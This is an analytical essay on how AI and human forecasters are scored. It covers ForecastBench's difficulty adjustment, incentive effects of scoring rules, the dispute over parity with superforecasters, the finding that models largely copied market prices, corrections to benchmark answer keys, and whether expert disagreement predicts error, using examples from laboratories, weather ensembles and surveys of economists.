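### ForecastBench's adjustment

For question i, ForecastBench calculates

adjusted Brier score = Brier score − γᵢ + γ̄

where γᵢ is the question's difficulty and γ̄ is the average difficulty. The benchmark estimates γᵢ differently for its two types of question.

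Market questions come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, and their difficulty is the Brier score of the market price. Suppose a model forecasts 70 percent, the market price is 60 percent, and the event happens. The model's Brier score is 0.09 and the market's is 0.16. With an average difficulty of 0.077, the adjusted score is 0.09 − 0.16 + 0.077, or 0.007.

ForecastBench generates its dataset questions from sources such as stock prices and conflict records. These questions have no market price, so it estimates their difficulty with two-way fixed effects, a regression that treats each score as the sum of a forecaster's effect, a question's effect and an error. Suppose model A scores 0.05 on question 1 and 0.15 on question 2, while model B scores 0.20 on question 2 and 0.30 on question 3. Their raw averages differ by 0.15, but B is only 0.05 worse on question 2, which both models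 answered. The regression attributes the other 0.10 to B's harder questions.

The regression can compare forecasters who answered none of the same questions, as long as other forecasters connect them. Bastani and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments, had no questions in common, so the comparison between them relied entirely on other models. Each link assumes that one forecaster's advantage over another is the same on every question. If models have improved mainly at looking up data, for instance, their advantage will depend on the questions, and errors can build up over a long chain of comparisons.

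The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, tested the adjustment on simulated forecasters whose true skill it knew. Dominus reports that the rank correlation with true skill was 0.91 for the difficulty-adjusted Brier score, 0.81 for the peer score, 0.78 for a Brier skill score (which measures improvement over a reference forecast), and 0.64 for the plain Brier score. The gap between 0.64 and 0.91 is large enough that some adjustment is clearly worthwhile. The advantage over the peer score is less certain because it may depend on how the institute simulated the forecasters, though its scenarios did include questions whose difficulty for the market was a poor guide to their difficulty for the forecasters.

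A market's Brier score on one question depends partly on luck. If the price is 90 percent, the question's difficulty, as measured by this score, is 0.01 when the event happens and 0.81 when it doesn't, even though the question was the same beforehand. This is mostly an advantage, because an unlikely outcome worsens the scores of the market and most forecasters together, and subtracting the market's score from a forecaster's removes this shared effect.

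Simulated worlds make it easier to separate difficulty from chance. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, describes how researchers can replay the strategy game Freeciv as often as they like and observe the whole distribution of outcomes. *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026) uses simulated worlds to compute an excess Brier score, the part of the expected score that a forecaster would avoid by knowing the event's true probability. On 750 Freeciv questions, 24 models had an average excess of 0.141, compared with 0.075 for always answering 50 percent. Questions still differed in difficulty after this correction. The three types on which the models did worst, such as whether any city would be destroyed, made up 9 percent of the questions and 14 percent of the total excess.

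### What division does to incentives

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, so forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they believe. Let p be a forecaster's belief that an event will happen and r the probability that the forecaster reports. The expected Brier score is

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r²

which is lowest at r = p. Subtracting the question's difficulty does not move this minimum. The difficulty may be 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, but the forecaster's report affects neither number. Subtracting the mean score of a group that includes the forecaster is also safe, because it only shrinks the forecaster's own term by a constant factor. The one exception is a forecaster who can move the reference itself, for example by trading in a thin market.

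Division is different if the divisor depends on the outcome. Let the divisor be d₁ if the event happens and d₀ if it doesn't. The expected score becomes

p(1 − r)² / d₁ + (1 − p)r² / d₀

Setting the derivative with respect to r to zero gives

r / (1 − r) = [p / (1 − p)] × (d₀ / d₁)

The best report has the forecaster's own odds multiplied by d₀/d₁, so honesty is best only if the two divisors are equal.

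Suppose five forecasters say 70, 75, 80, 85 and 90 percent, so the crowd's forecast is 80 percent. A sixth believes the probability is 50 percent.

| Divisor | If the event happens | If it doesn't | Sixth forecaster's best report |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| Crowd's Brier score | 0.04 | 0.64 | 94% |
| Standard deviation of the five Brier scores | 0.032 | 0.127 | 80% |
| Standard deviation of the five forecasts | 0.079 | 0.079 | 50% |

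When the crowd forecasts 80 percent, dividing a forecaster's error by the crowd's realized error rewards the forecaster for reporting 16 times the odds they believe. The crowd's error is much smaller if the event happens, so dividing by it inflates the forecaster's error in that case. Someone who believes the chance is 50 percent has an expected score of 3.32 if they report it honestly and 0.74 if they report 94 percent, where lower is better. Someone who believes the chance is only 20 percent gets the best expected score by reporting 80 percent, the same as the crowd.

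This matters even if nobody is trying to game the score. If the true probability is 50 percent, a model that forecasts 50 percent will usually rank below one that forecasts 94 percent, although the second model's expected Brier score is worse (0.44 against 0.25). Training or tuning a model on such a ratio would also push it toward exaggerating the crowd's view.

The distortion is much weaker if the evaluator adds up scores over hundreds of questions and then divides the forecaster's total by the crowd's, because one outcome barely changes the total. When forecasters all answer the same questions, this ratio also ranks them exactly as the Brier score does. Vaticinus Research still prefers differences to ratios, citing earlier work that found ratios biased and fragile in small samples.

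To standardize scores, the Good Judgment Project divided by the standard deviation of Brier scores, which is also known only after the outcome. In the table, dividing by it raises the best report from 50 to 80 percent. The project had told participants it would judge them by their Brier scores, so the standardization probably did not change how they forecast, but it could still favor people who exaggerated the crowd's view.

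The crowd's spread is fixed before the outcome, so dividing by it keeps the score proper on each question, meaning that forecasters still do best by reporting what they believe. But it gives more weight to questions on which the forecasters agreed. The objection to dividing by the spread in forecasting is therefore about which questions should count most.

ForecastBench's own headline number has a small incentive problem. In March 2026 the benchmark adopted the Brier Index, which Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, define as

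Brier Index = 100 × (1 − √Brier score)

On the index, perfect forecasts score 100 and always answering 50 percent scores 50. An adjusted Brier score of 0.086, the superforecasters' result at the time, becomes 70.6, and the best models' 0.103 becomes 67.9. Kučinskas and colleagues first said that the index was strictly proper, then corrected this after readers objected. With a single question, the index depends on the absolute error, so someone who believes an event is 70 percent likely does best by reporting 100 percent. With ten independent questions, the best report is very close to the forecaster's actual belief, and ForecastBench uses hundreds. The index also leaves the ranking unchanged, because the benchmark averages the Brier scores before taking the square root.

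### The claim of parity with superforecasters

In late 2025 Bastani and colleagues reported an adjusted Brier score of 0.081 for the superforecasters and 0.101 for GPT-4.5, the best model. They also found that GPT-4.5 was largely copying market prices. ForecastBench's tournament leaderboard allows any method, and forecasters can see a recent market price for each market question. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices and matched them exactly on 26 of 122 questions.

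As of April 2026, the superforecasters still led on market questions, by 80.3 to 75.8 on the Brier Index. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* converted these scores to Brier scores of about 0.039 and 0.059. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services, also stressed that people and current models had answered different questions, so even this lead depended on the difficulty adjustment.

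In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Tests of equal accuracy gave a p-value of 0.41 for the best system, from Cassi AI, and p-values between 0.14 and 0.16 for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, which no model had done before.

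A high p-value means only that the data show no clear difference between two forecasters, who may still differ in skill. Only 57 of the superforecasters' market questions had resolved by August. The institute noted that the confidence intervals overlapped substantially and that its comparison relied on an extrapolation that becomes less reliable over time, since it had last collected superforecasts in 2024.

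Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected a week later that the human forecasts came from a single round in July 2024, in which people worked largely alone and barely updated their forecasts. It cited experimental evidence that teams forecast better than individuals. It also argued that some market questions, such as whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo, were really dataset questions, and that the institute had not addressed copying.

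The age of the human forecasts matters because the models have since answered different questions, so the result depends on the adjustment for question difficulty. Age alone would not be a problem, since people's skill probably changes little in two years. The point about teams is a fair objection to calling the 2024 result the best that people can do, but it doesn't affect a comparison with superforecasters who work alone.

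Good Judgment also described a Financial Times test that compared an AI system's forecasts of the Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions with market prices. The system did about as well as the market, and its explanations showed that it relied heavily on market-based trackers. This is consistent with copying the market, but copying is especially easy for interest-rate decisions because traders watch them so closely.

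### The copier line

In *The Copier Line*, published in August, Dominus worked out what a forecaster would score on market questions by submitting the market price. On the adjusted scale, copying the price from the day the forecast is due scores exactly the average difficulty, which was 0.0769. That is 72.3 on the Brier Index. Forecasters did not see this price, however. They saw one from ten days earlier, whose Brier score was 0.0076 worse, so copying it scores

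100 × (1 − √(0.0769 + 0.0076)) = 70.9

The superforecasters scored 75.6, which is 4.7 points above this line, and Cassi's system scored 76.6, which is 5.7 points above it. Of the 273 leaderboard entries, 204 were at or below the line. A score of 70 is therefore no improvement on the information in the prompt, even though it is well above the 50 that comes from always answering 50 percent.

Dominus also compared ForecastBench's runs of the same models with and without the price. The models' median score was 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, still lower than they would have scored by submitting the price unchanged.

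Of the 527 entries with enough resolved questions, 442 did significantly worse than the market, and none did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. In uncorrected tests, Cassi's system and the superforecasters beat the market by 0.022 and 0.017 Brier points. Dominus reasonably gives these two more credence than other entries, because the earlier dispute had already singled them out. The headline that 442 entries lost to the price they were shown is slightly unfair, because the test used the due-date price, which was ten days newer than the one they saw.

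*The Copier Line* also explains an odd change on the leaderboard. Between April and August, the superforecasters' index on market questions fell by 4.7 points, from 80.3 to 75.6, although their forecasts never changed. Their adjusted score before adding the average difficulty stayed at −0.0173. But as more questions resolved, the average difficulty rose from about 0.056 to 0.077:

April: 100 × (1 − √(0.056 − 0.017)) = 80.3

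August: 100 × (1 − √(0.077 − 0.017)) = 75.6

Comparing the superforecasters' score from April with a model's from August would overstate the superforecasters' performance by about five points. Scores from the same date are comparable, but the best way to track progress is to report the adjusted difference from the market, which does not depend on the current pool of questions.

A more serious problem is that subtracting the market's Brier score may overcorrect for difficulty. Dominus found that when the market's score is one unit higher, the average forecaster's score is only about 0.67 units higher. The average forecaster does worse than the market overall, but the gap is smaller on questions where the market's score is high. Suppose the market's average score is 0.04 on one set of questions and 0.24 on a harder set. The average forecaster's score would be about 0.13 higher on the harder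 set, but the adjustment would subtract an extra 0.20, so the forecaster would look about 0.07 better there.

Cautious or noisy forecasts will generally produce this pattern even if the forecasters have no special insight into hard questions. For example, someone who always answers 50 percent scores 0.25 on every question, which is much worse than the market when the market is confident and right, and no worse when the price is 50 percent. Among the 90 entries that beat the market or could not be distinguished from it, the effect was less than half as large.

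The adjustment had little influence on the dispute. When Dominus adjusted for the superforecasters' mix of questions, their advantage over the market changed from 0.0173 to 0.0179. The adjustment could still mislead in another comparison if one forecaster's questions were much harder than another's.

Vaticinus Research addressed copying more directly by measuring how much a forecast helps predict outcomes once the market price is known. Across 25 rounds, the gain from frontier models was about 0.001 nats per question and did not grow between 2024 and 2026. The gain from superforecasters was about 0.09 nats, though only one round of human forecasts was available. Externally submitted systems that search for information and use tools did somewhat better than the other models, but Vaticinus Research considers that result fragile. A system can therefore match superforecasters on the Brier score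 and still be far less useful to someone who already knows the market price.

### Comparing forecasters on the same questions

The simplest way to deal with difficulty is to compare forecasters only on questions that both answered. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* reports an overall Brier Index of 73.3 for its own system and 70.5 for Grok 4.20, but Grok answered only the first of two sets of questions, which was the harder one for the paper's system. On that set, the paper's system scored 71.9, so half of the 2.8-point gap came from the difference in questions. The remaining 1.4-point gap was not statistically significant.

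Metaculus regularly runs such a comparison between AI systems and its professional forecasters. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that a team of the ten best AI systems finished 0.26 points per question behind a team of ten professionals, a difference far from statistically significant (p = 0.94). The gap had been 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.25 points in spring 2026. Four professionals still outranked every individual AI system. The comparison needs no estimate of question difficulty, and its results support the claim that AI has come close to expert forecasters.

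The same method can test whether people add anything to the market price. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) compares forecasts and prices for 16 races on the day before the election. The count in Alaska was unfinished. If the Democrat won there, the superforecasters' average Brier score would be 0.086 and the market's would be 0.101. If the Republican won, the scores would be 0.108 and 0.130. The superforecasters' advantage is similar to the one on ForecastBench, but they and the market favored different candidates in only one race, and races in the same election tend to go the same way.

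The Forecasting Research Institute planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026, which could again test people and current models on the same questions. No results had appeared by early December. In November, after talking to people at the institute, Alexander still cited the July announcement as the evidence from ForecastBench.

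## Keeping raw error and setting the tolerance by use

The harm from a wrong answer depends on the size of the error and the decision someone bases on it, and disagreement among experts changes neither. For example, an overdose harms a patient just as much if doctors would have disagreed about the right dose. This is the argument for keeping the raw error and setting the tolerance by the intended use.

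Suppose a model recommends a dose for each of two drugs, and five doctors independently do the same. Blood tests later show that the right dose of each drug was the mean of the doctors' recommendations.

| | Drug A | Drug B |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors' doses (mg) | 40, 60, 80, 100, 120 | 49, 50, 50, 50, 51 |
| Right dose (mg) | 80 | 50 |
| Largest safe error (mg) | 20 | 10 |
| Model's dose (mg) | 110 | 53 |
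| Raw error (mg) | 30 | 3 |
| Expert spread (mg) | 31.6 | 0.7 |
| Scaled error | 0.9 | 4.2 |

An evaluator who accepts scaled errors up to 2 would pass the dangerous dose of drug A and fail the safe dose of drug B. Two of the doctors missed the right dose of drug A by more than the model did. Their errors are a reason to distrust those doctors too, but they don't make 110 mg safe.

Raw error is also an imperfect measure of harm. Suppose the legal limit for lead in wine is 200 micrograms per liter. If a wine contains 210 and the reading is 190, an error of only 20 lets an illegal wine through. If a wine contains 20 and the reading is 60, the error is twice as large but doesn't affect whether the wine is allowed. An average of raw errors wouldn't show this difference, so the evaluator also has to check whether errors change the decision.

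### The cost of a wrong decision

Analytical chemists have a definition of a tolerable error. Thompson, Ellison and Wood (2006), in *The International Harmonized Protocol for the proficiency testing of analytical chemistry laboratories*, call a measurement fit for purpose if its uncertainty minimizes the expected total cost:

expected cost = cost of the measurement + (probability of a wrong decision × cost of a wrong decision)

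Suppose a quick test costs $100 and leads to a wrong decision 5 percent of the time, while a careful test costs $600 and does so 0.5 percent of the time. For a customer who loses $2,000 from a wrong decision, the expected cost is $200 with the quick test and $610 with the careful one. For a customer who loses $50,000, it is $2,600 with the quick test and $850 with the careful one. The quick test is therefore good enough for the first customer but not the second, even though its error rate is the same for both.

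Thompson and colleagues say, for example, that an uncertainty of 10 percent is probably adequate for environmental samples, but that it has to be much smaller for shipments of scrap containing gold because it affects the price. They concede that chemists and their customers rarely do the calculation formally, but they expect the two to agree at least on what is good enough.

### What laboratories divide by

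Proficiency testing is the most developed precedent for setting tolerances this way. The protocol's z-score divides a laboratory's difference from the assigned value by σₚ, the standard deviation for proficiency assessment. In the protocol, σₚ represents how precise laboratories ought to be to meet their customers' needs, so it doesn't have to be the spread of anyone's results. An unbiased laboratory that is exactly that precise will score between −2 and 2 about 95 percent of the time.

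ISO 13528 (ISO, 2022), the international standard for scoring these tests, lists five ways to set σₚ: what experts expect, experience from earlier rounds, a general model, a previous study of the method's precision, and the results of the current round. The standard is relevant beyond chemistry, since ISO notes that its procedures can also be used to assess expert opinions if an organizer can compare them objectively with a reference value or a consensus.

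Thompson and colleagues recommend only z-scores based on fitness for purpose. Their main objection to using the participants' own spread is that about 95 percent of laboratories then get an acceptable score in every round, however good or bad they are. Suppose customers need a σₚ of 5, and one laboratory's result is off by 12 in each of two rounds. The standard deviation of the laboratories' results is 5 in the first round and 15 in the second, after most of them have switched to a cheaper method. Dividing by that standard deviation gives the laboratory a z-score of 2.4 in the first round and 0.8 in the second, while dividing by σₚ gives 2.4 in both.

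| | Careful round | Careless round |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the results | 5 | 15 |
| z for an error of 12, dividing by that standard deviation | 2.4 | 0.8 |
| z for an error of 12, dividing by a fixed σₚ of 5 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Laboratories within ±2, dividing by that standard deviation | 95% | 95% |
| Laboratories within ±2, dividing by a fixed σₚ of 5 | 95% | 50% |

When the divisor is the participants' spread, the laboratory's score improves because the others got worse. Customers couldn't tell from the scores that half the results were now inadequate. The divisor also changes from round to round, so a laboratory can't track its progress, and the scores give a uniformly poor field no incentive to improve. Pooling several rounds makes the divisor more stable but doesn't restore the incentive.

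The comparison with AI evaluation is inexact because a laboratory's own errors add to the participants' spread, whereas a model is usually not one of the experts whose spread becomes the divisor. But a model's score still improves if the evaluator recruits less careful experts.

A tolerance based on use can vary from item to item, as long as the use justifies the variation. For lead in wine, Thompson and colleagues suggest a formula for σₚ that adds a fixed fraction of the legal limit to 20 percent of the assigned value. If the fraction is a quarter and the limit is 200, σₚ is 54 for a wine that contains 20 (270 percent of the concentration) and 90 for a wine that contains 200 (45 percent). High relative precision would waste money when a wine is far from the limit. The organizer publishes the formula before sending out the samples, so laboratories can check whether their methods are good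 enough.

### Disagreement as a warning

The protocol does use the participants' disagreement as a reason to investigate. If the standard deviation of the results is more than about 1.2 times σₚ, the organizer looks at how the results are distributed. The laboratories may be struggling with the measurement, or two groups may be using methods that give different answers. If independent information shows that one group is right, its typical result becomes the assigned value. If the organizer can't resolve the question, it gives up on a consensus and issues no individual scores for that round.

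The organizer also checks how precise the assigned value is. Thompson and colleagues would label the scores provisional if the assigned value's variance is more than a tenth of σₚ², and withhold the scores if it is above a second limit, which the organizer sets somewhere below half of σₚ². They reject Eurachem's remedy of adding the uncertainty to the divisor, because the scores would look normal and hide that the reference was poor. The same objection applies to dividing by the experts' spread when the spread is large because the reference is bad.

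### Repairing the answer key

An AI evaluator can likewise investigate why experts disagree with a benchmark's answer key or with each other. If the key is wrong or the question is unclear, the evaluator can correct or remove the item.

Dividing the error by expert disagreement is a poor substitute for correcting a wrong answer key. Suppose the right answer to a question is 50, but the key says 80 because of a common mistake. Three of five experts also answer 80 and two answer 50, so their standard deviation is 16.4. A model that answers 50 has a raw error of 30, or 1.8 after dividing by the standard deviation, while a model that answers 80 has no error. Dividing reduces the penalty for the right answer, but the model that answers 80 still ranks higher until the key is corrected.

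Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a test of 2,500 very hard academic questions, shows how common such mistakes can be. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that FutureHouse, a research organization that builds AI for science, found answers that were incorrect or misleading according to the published literature in about 29 percent of the chemistry and biology questions. The original reviewers had spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check its accuracy fully. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) nonetheless wrote in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* that every question has an unambiguous answer that is easy to verify. FutureHouse used both human review and AI analysis in its audit, and released a smaller, vetted set of questions.

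*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) audited the whole test in two stages. First, outside specialists judged each question and answer, several leading models attempted the question eight times, and in-house experts weighed the evidence. Only 668 items passed unchanged. Then two independent teams proposed corrections to the flawed items, and experts chose or combined them without changing what each question was meant to test. This produced 1,143 revised items. The other 689 remained uncertain, some because experts still disagreed.

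One faulty item concerned speculative decoding, a technique in which a draft model proposes text and a target model accepts or rejects it. The question was what acceptance rate to expect if the same model plays both roles. The original answer key gave a rate below 1, on the grounds that computer chips round numbers slightly differently in the two roles. In theory the rate is exactly 1, so the key penalized models for the right answer.

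More than 668 of the 2,500 items had correct answers, because many of the revised items had a flaw only in the written explanation, which does not affect scores. When Zhai and colleagues tested models on the text-only questions, accuracy rose by about 30 to 40 percentage points on items whose question or answer had changed, and by about 8 to 11 points overall. The ratio of these gains implies that the changed items made up roughly a quarter of the text-only test, close to FutureHouse's figure for chemistry and biology.

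| | Full test, before | Full test, after | Revised items, before | Revised items, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% |

No model overtook another on the full test, but Gemini 3 Pro's lead over GPT-5.2 shrank from 7.1 points to 4.9. Faulty items had also made the models look more overconfident than they were. On the revised items, GPT-5.2's calibration error, which measures the mismatch between its stated confidence and its accuracy, fell from 63 to 28.

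Grok 4.1 did much better on the revised items than on the full test, which suggests that many of them were fairly easy once corrected. One likely reason is that HLE's makers accepted only questions where leading models' answers didn't match the key, so an easy question with a wrong key could get in. The gains on revised items may also be somewhat inflated. The auditors used models' answers to help find flawed items and models' suggestions to help repair them, so some of the new keys may contain mistakes that models tend to make, even though experts made the final decisions.

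The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, which made HLE, have since produced their own refined version, HLE-Diamond. According to Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, it contains 1,000 questions refined with input from research communities. Half test reasoning and half test knowledge, and 272 include images. Artificial Analysis warns that scores on HLE-Diamond are not directly comparable with its scores on the original, for which it used only the 2,158 text questions. It gives the same warning about its own knowledge test, AA-Omniscience, which it cut from 6,000 questions to 3,000 while fixing ambiguous and mistaken ones. After such repairs, evaluators therefore have to rerun older models to compare them with newer ones.

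Repair also works better in some subjects than others. Zhai and colleagues attempted it only in mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science, where experts can check a correction. Among the items that failed the first stage, 37 percent of the mathematics answers were definitely wrong, while most of the answers in engineering and the humanities were uncertain. Deleting every uncertain item would leave those fields underrepresented in the test, so it is better to keep the uncertain items as a separate set, as Zhai and colleagues do.

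### Where the tolerance comes from

Defenders of scaling can reply that a tolerance has to come from somewhere, and that it often comes from experts' disagreement anyway. Thompson and colleagues expect σₚ to rest on the professional judgment of a scheme's advisory committee. In food analysis, they note, many people take it from the Horwitz function:

σₚ = 0.02 × c^0.8495

where c is the concentration as a fraction of the sample's mass. This gives a tolerance of 4 percent of the concentration when the substance makes up a hundredth of the sample, and 16 percent when it makes up a millionth. But the function also describes how much laboratories' results typically differ, so the standard for what they should achieve is close to what they already do. Similarly, Nikolov and colleagues took their tolerances for organ outlines from clinicians' differences.

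This is a fair criticism of the claim that tolerances come purely from use. Fixing them in advance still helps, because it stops a careless panel from loosening the standard for the items it rates. But a fixed tolerance doesn't protect against an error shared by the experts whose consensus is the reference.

For many tasks, the harm from an error also can't be measured. Nobody can easily say how much harm it does to give an essay a 4 instead of a 5, and users of a general-purpose model have very different needs. Thompson and colleagues accept that there may be no suitable σₚ when laboratories work for many different purposes. They would then publish the assigned value, its uncertainty and perhaps each laboratory's raw error, and let each laboratory agree on a σₚ with its customer. An error of 6 units would be a z-score of 3 for a customer who needs a σₚ of 2, and 0.6 for one who needs only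 a σₚ of 10. AI evaluators could do the same, but they couldn't meaningfully average errors over items in different units, as they can when they scale errors by the experts' spread.

A tolerance can also be so tight that no expert meets it. Suppose a treatment decision requires a bone age within 0.3 years of the true value. With the spread of 0.68 years in the BoneXpert study, and assuming normally distributed errors, only about a third of single expert ratings would be that close. BoneXpert, whose error is about 0.35 years, would be close enough about 60 percent of the time. If the clinic needs 95 percent of readings to be within the tolerance, both fail. This is useful to know, because it means the decision should not depend on a single reading. But a clinic that has to read the X-ray anyway also needs to know that the program is more precise than one doctor, and a pass-or-fail test would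 not show this.

Expert disagreement also limits which tolerances an evaluator can check. If a tolerance of 0.3 years is two standard deviations, σₚ is 0.15. For unqualified scores, Thompson and colleagues' rule would then require the experts' average to have a standard error of at most 0.047 years. The study had six experts, but with a spread of 0.68 years between experts, meeting that limit would take 206 per image.

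## Does disagreement predict error?

Dividing a model's error by the experts' spread assumes that experts disagree most on the items where large errors are to be expected, and shared mistakes can break this assumption. Write expert i's answer to an item as

xᵢ = T + B + eᵢ

where T is the true answer, B is the error that all the experts share, and eᵢ is the expert's own error, which averages zero and has a standard deviation of σ. T and B are the same for everyone, so they cancel out of the differences between the experts' answers. The spread therefore measures only σ. The consensus of n experts has an expected squared error of

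B² + σ²/n

and adding experts shrinks only the second term.

Suppose the true answer is 50, but the experts share an error of 5, so their answers cluster around 55 with a standard deviation of 1. A model that answers 50 is exactly right but is scored as five standard deviations wrong. A model that copies the consensus is wrong by 5 but has a scaled error of 0. Raw error against the consensus also ranks the second model higher, but dividing by the spread increases the penalty for the right answer as the experts agree more closely. With a standard deviation of 0.5, the right answer would be scored as ten standard deviations wrong.

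The spread can still be useful when experts share an error. If shared error typically puts the consensus off by about twice the spread on every item, the evaluator can double all the divisors, which doesn't change how models rank. The spread is misleading when experts agree closely on items where they are badly wrong. Whether errors grow with the spread therefore matters more than whether the two are the same size.

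### Weather ensembles

Weather forecasting is the best place to test this, because outcomes arrive every day. Forecasters run a model many times with small differences in the starting conditions or in the model itself. The set of runs is an ensemble and each run is a member. In a well-calibrated ensemble, the real weather looks like one more member. If the variance among n members is s², the real weather varies around the center of the distribution with variance s², and the members' mean varies around it with variance s²/n. Adding the two gives

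expected squared error of the mean = s² × (n + 1)/n

With 50 ensemble members, the typical error of the ensemble mean should be 1.01 times the spread. *FourCastNet 3* (2025), which describes an AI weather model, gives this relation as a spread-to-error ratio that should be close to 1.

In the shared-error model, the consensus has an expected squared error of B² + σ²/n, which matches the ensemble formula only if the typical shared error is as large as the spread. The members of a good ensemble do miss together when the weather takes an unlikely turn, but their spread shows how large such misses tend to be. Designers choose the differences between members with this in mind. Nobody chooses radiologists this way, so their disagreement may not show how large their shared errors are.

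Some recent AI ensembles have much less spread than the relation requires. *Physics-Guided Flow-Map Matching for Precipitation Nowcasting* (2026) presents a 16-member ensemble for short-range rain forecasts whose spread is only about 0.43 times its error. But this ratio stays nearly constant as the forecasts reach further ahead, so the spread is a good guide to how errors grow with time, and multiplying it by about 2.3 would largely correct its size.

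*Rigorous uncertainty quantification of probabilistic AI weather forecasts with conformal prediction* (Asch, Rossellini et al., 2026) tested how often temperature and precipitation from 2022 to 2024 fell inside the 90 percent ranges forecast by three leading global models, GenCast, AIFS-ENS and NeuralGCM. In most cases, fewer than 90 percent of observations fell inside, so the ranges were too narrow, although NeuralGCM's precipitation ranges were sometimes too wide. Earlier evaluations, including some that used the spread-error ratio, had suggested that models of this type are well calibrated. The models did worse on extreme weather. Some of that drop is unavoidable, because selecting days by their extreme outcomes also selects days when forecasts missed. Larger ensembles would not solve the problem, since all the members share the model's structural errors.

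An ensemble can also satisfy the relation by accident. Suppose the spread is 2 degrees every day, while the error is 1 degree on half the days and 2.65 degrees on the other half. The root mean square error is 2 degrees, which matches the spread (ignoring the small correction for ensemble size), but the spread can't be used to predict which days will have the larger error.

*Are we misdiagnosing ensemble forecast reliability?* (Dirkson and Buehner, 2025) proves that a reliable ensemble must meet the relation, but that an unreliable one can meet it too. In one simulation with 50 members, the true state has a variance of 1 over time and each member has a variance of 4, so the members exaggerate departures from normal conditions. The covariance is 3.3 between two members and 1.8 between a member and the truth. The average squared spread is 4 − 3.3, or 0.70. The squared error of the mean is 0.70/50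 + 1 + 3.3 − 2 × 1.8, or 0.71, as the relation requires. Yet when the ensemble predicts something extreme, the truth is usually closer to normal.

Dirkson and Buehner also use five-day temperature forecasts to show that this behavior is plausible in an operational ensemble. Forecasting centers that tune an ensemble until its average spread matches its average error may therefore make the forecasts worse. A better check compares spread and error separately for forecasts with small and large spreads, and for ordinary and extreme predictions.

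### Economic forecasters

Since 1968, the US Survey of Professional Forecasters has asked economists every quarter for their forecasts and for the probabilities they give to different ranges of outcomes. This lets researchers compare the differences between forecasters with each forecaster's own uncertainty. Zarnowitz and Lambros (1992, first published in 1987) did this in *Consensus and Uncertainty in Economic Prediction* for 80 regular participants from 1969 to 1981. They measured each person's uncertainty by the standard deviation of their probability distribution. The table gives averages, in percentage points, for forecasts made about one and a half quarters before the end of the year being forecast (the shortest horizon) and about four and a half quarters before (the longest).

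| | Forecasters' own uncertainty | Spread of their forecasts | Consensus too low by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation, shortest horizon | 0.76 | 0.34 | 0.19 |
| Inflation, longest horizon | 0.86 | 0.70 | 1.20 |
| Growth of output in dollars, shortest horizon | 0.81 | 0.39 | 0.44 |
| Growth of output in dollars, longest horizon | 0.98 | 1.14 | 0.88 |

At the shortest horizon, the forecasters were about twice as uncertain as their spread suggested. The spread also changed more than uncertainty did. For output growth, the spread nearly tripled between the shortest and longest horizons, while uncertainty rose by only a fifth. With all horizons pooled, an extra percentage point of spread was associated with only about 0.2 points more uncertainty. The pooled correlation was 0.71 for output growth and 0.53 for inflation, but within single horizons it ranged from −0.28 to 0.76. Each horizon covered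 only 10 to 13 years, so the low correlations are weak evidence of no relationship.

Zarnowitz and Lambros suggest that uncertainty can also reduce disagreement. When the outlook is unclear, forecasters have more reason to avoid being wrong alone, so they pay closer attention to one another and their forecasts become more alike.

The inflation forecasts also clearly shared an error. At the longest horizon, the consensus was too low by 1.2 points on average, while the spread was only 0.7. An AI model that had correctly predicted the inflation of the 1970s would often have looked like an outlier. Shared errors persist in the survey. *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) finds a significant correlation among participants' errors in forecasting growth, inflation, unemployment and industrial production.

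Later research mostly casts doubt on the spread as a measure of uncertainty. The economists Lahiri and Sheng argued in 2010 that it misses uncertainty about future shocks that will hit every forecast at once. If so, the spread should work better in calm periods, when such shocks are small, and they found that it did in the American survey.

In *A Closer Look at the Behavior of Uncertainty and Disagreement*, Rich and Tracy (2018) looked for the same pattern in the European Central Bank's survey from 1999 to 2017. For each of about 40 participants per quarter, they measured the average distance between that person's forecast and the others' forecasts, and the width of the person's range of outcomes. They found no economically meaningful relationship between the two, either in the calm years before 2008 or in the more volatile years after 2009. A broader measure of disagreement, which compared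 people's whole probability distributions, explained somewhat more, but still little.

Recent data show that forecasters' disagreement and their individual uncertainty can diverge widely. The Banque de France reported in 2026 that euro-area forecasters nearly all expected inflation close to the 2 percent target that year. They disagreed very little, but their individual uncertainty was in the top tenth of values since 1999. *Tolerable Inflation, Intolerable Uncertainty* (2026) describes the reverse case, in which forecasters disagree more when inflation is below target, but each remains as confident as before. At the target, disagreement makes up only a tenth of the combined variance, so the spread among forecasters is about a third of the combined standard deviation.

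Experts can agree even when they are uncertain. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) models forecasters who all fall back on the long-run average when their information is out of date, so their forecasts converge even as each forecaster becomes less certain. A panel of experts who know little about an unusual case could agree for the same reason.

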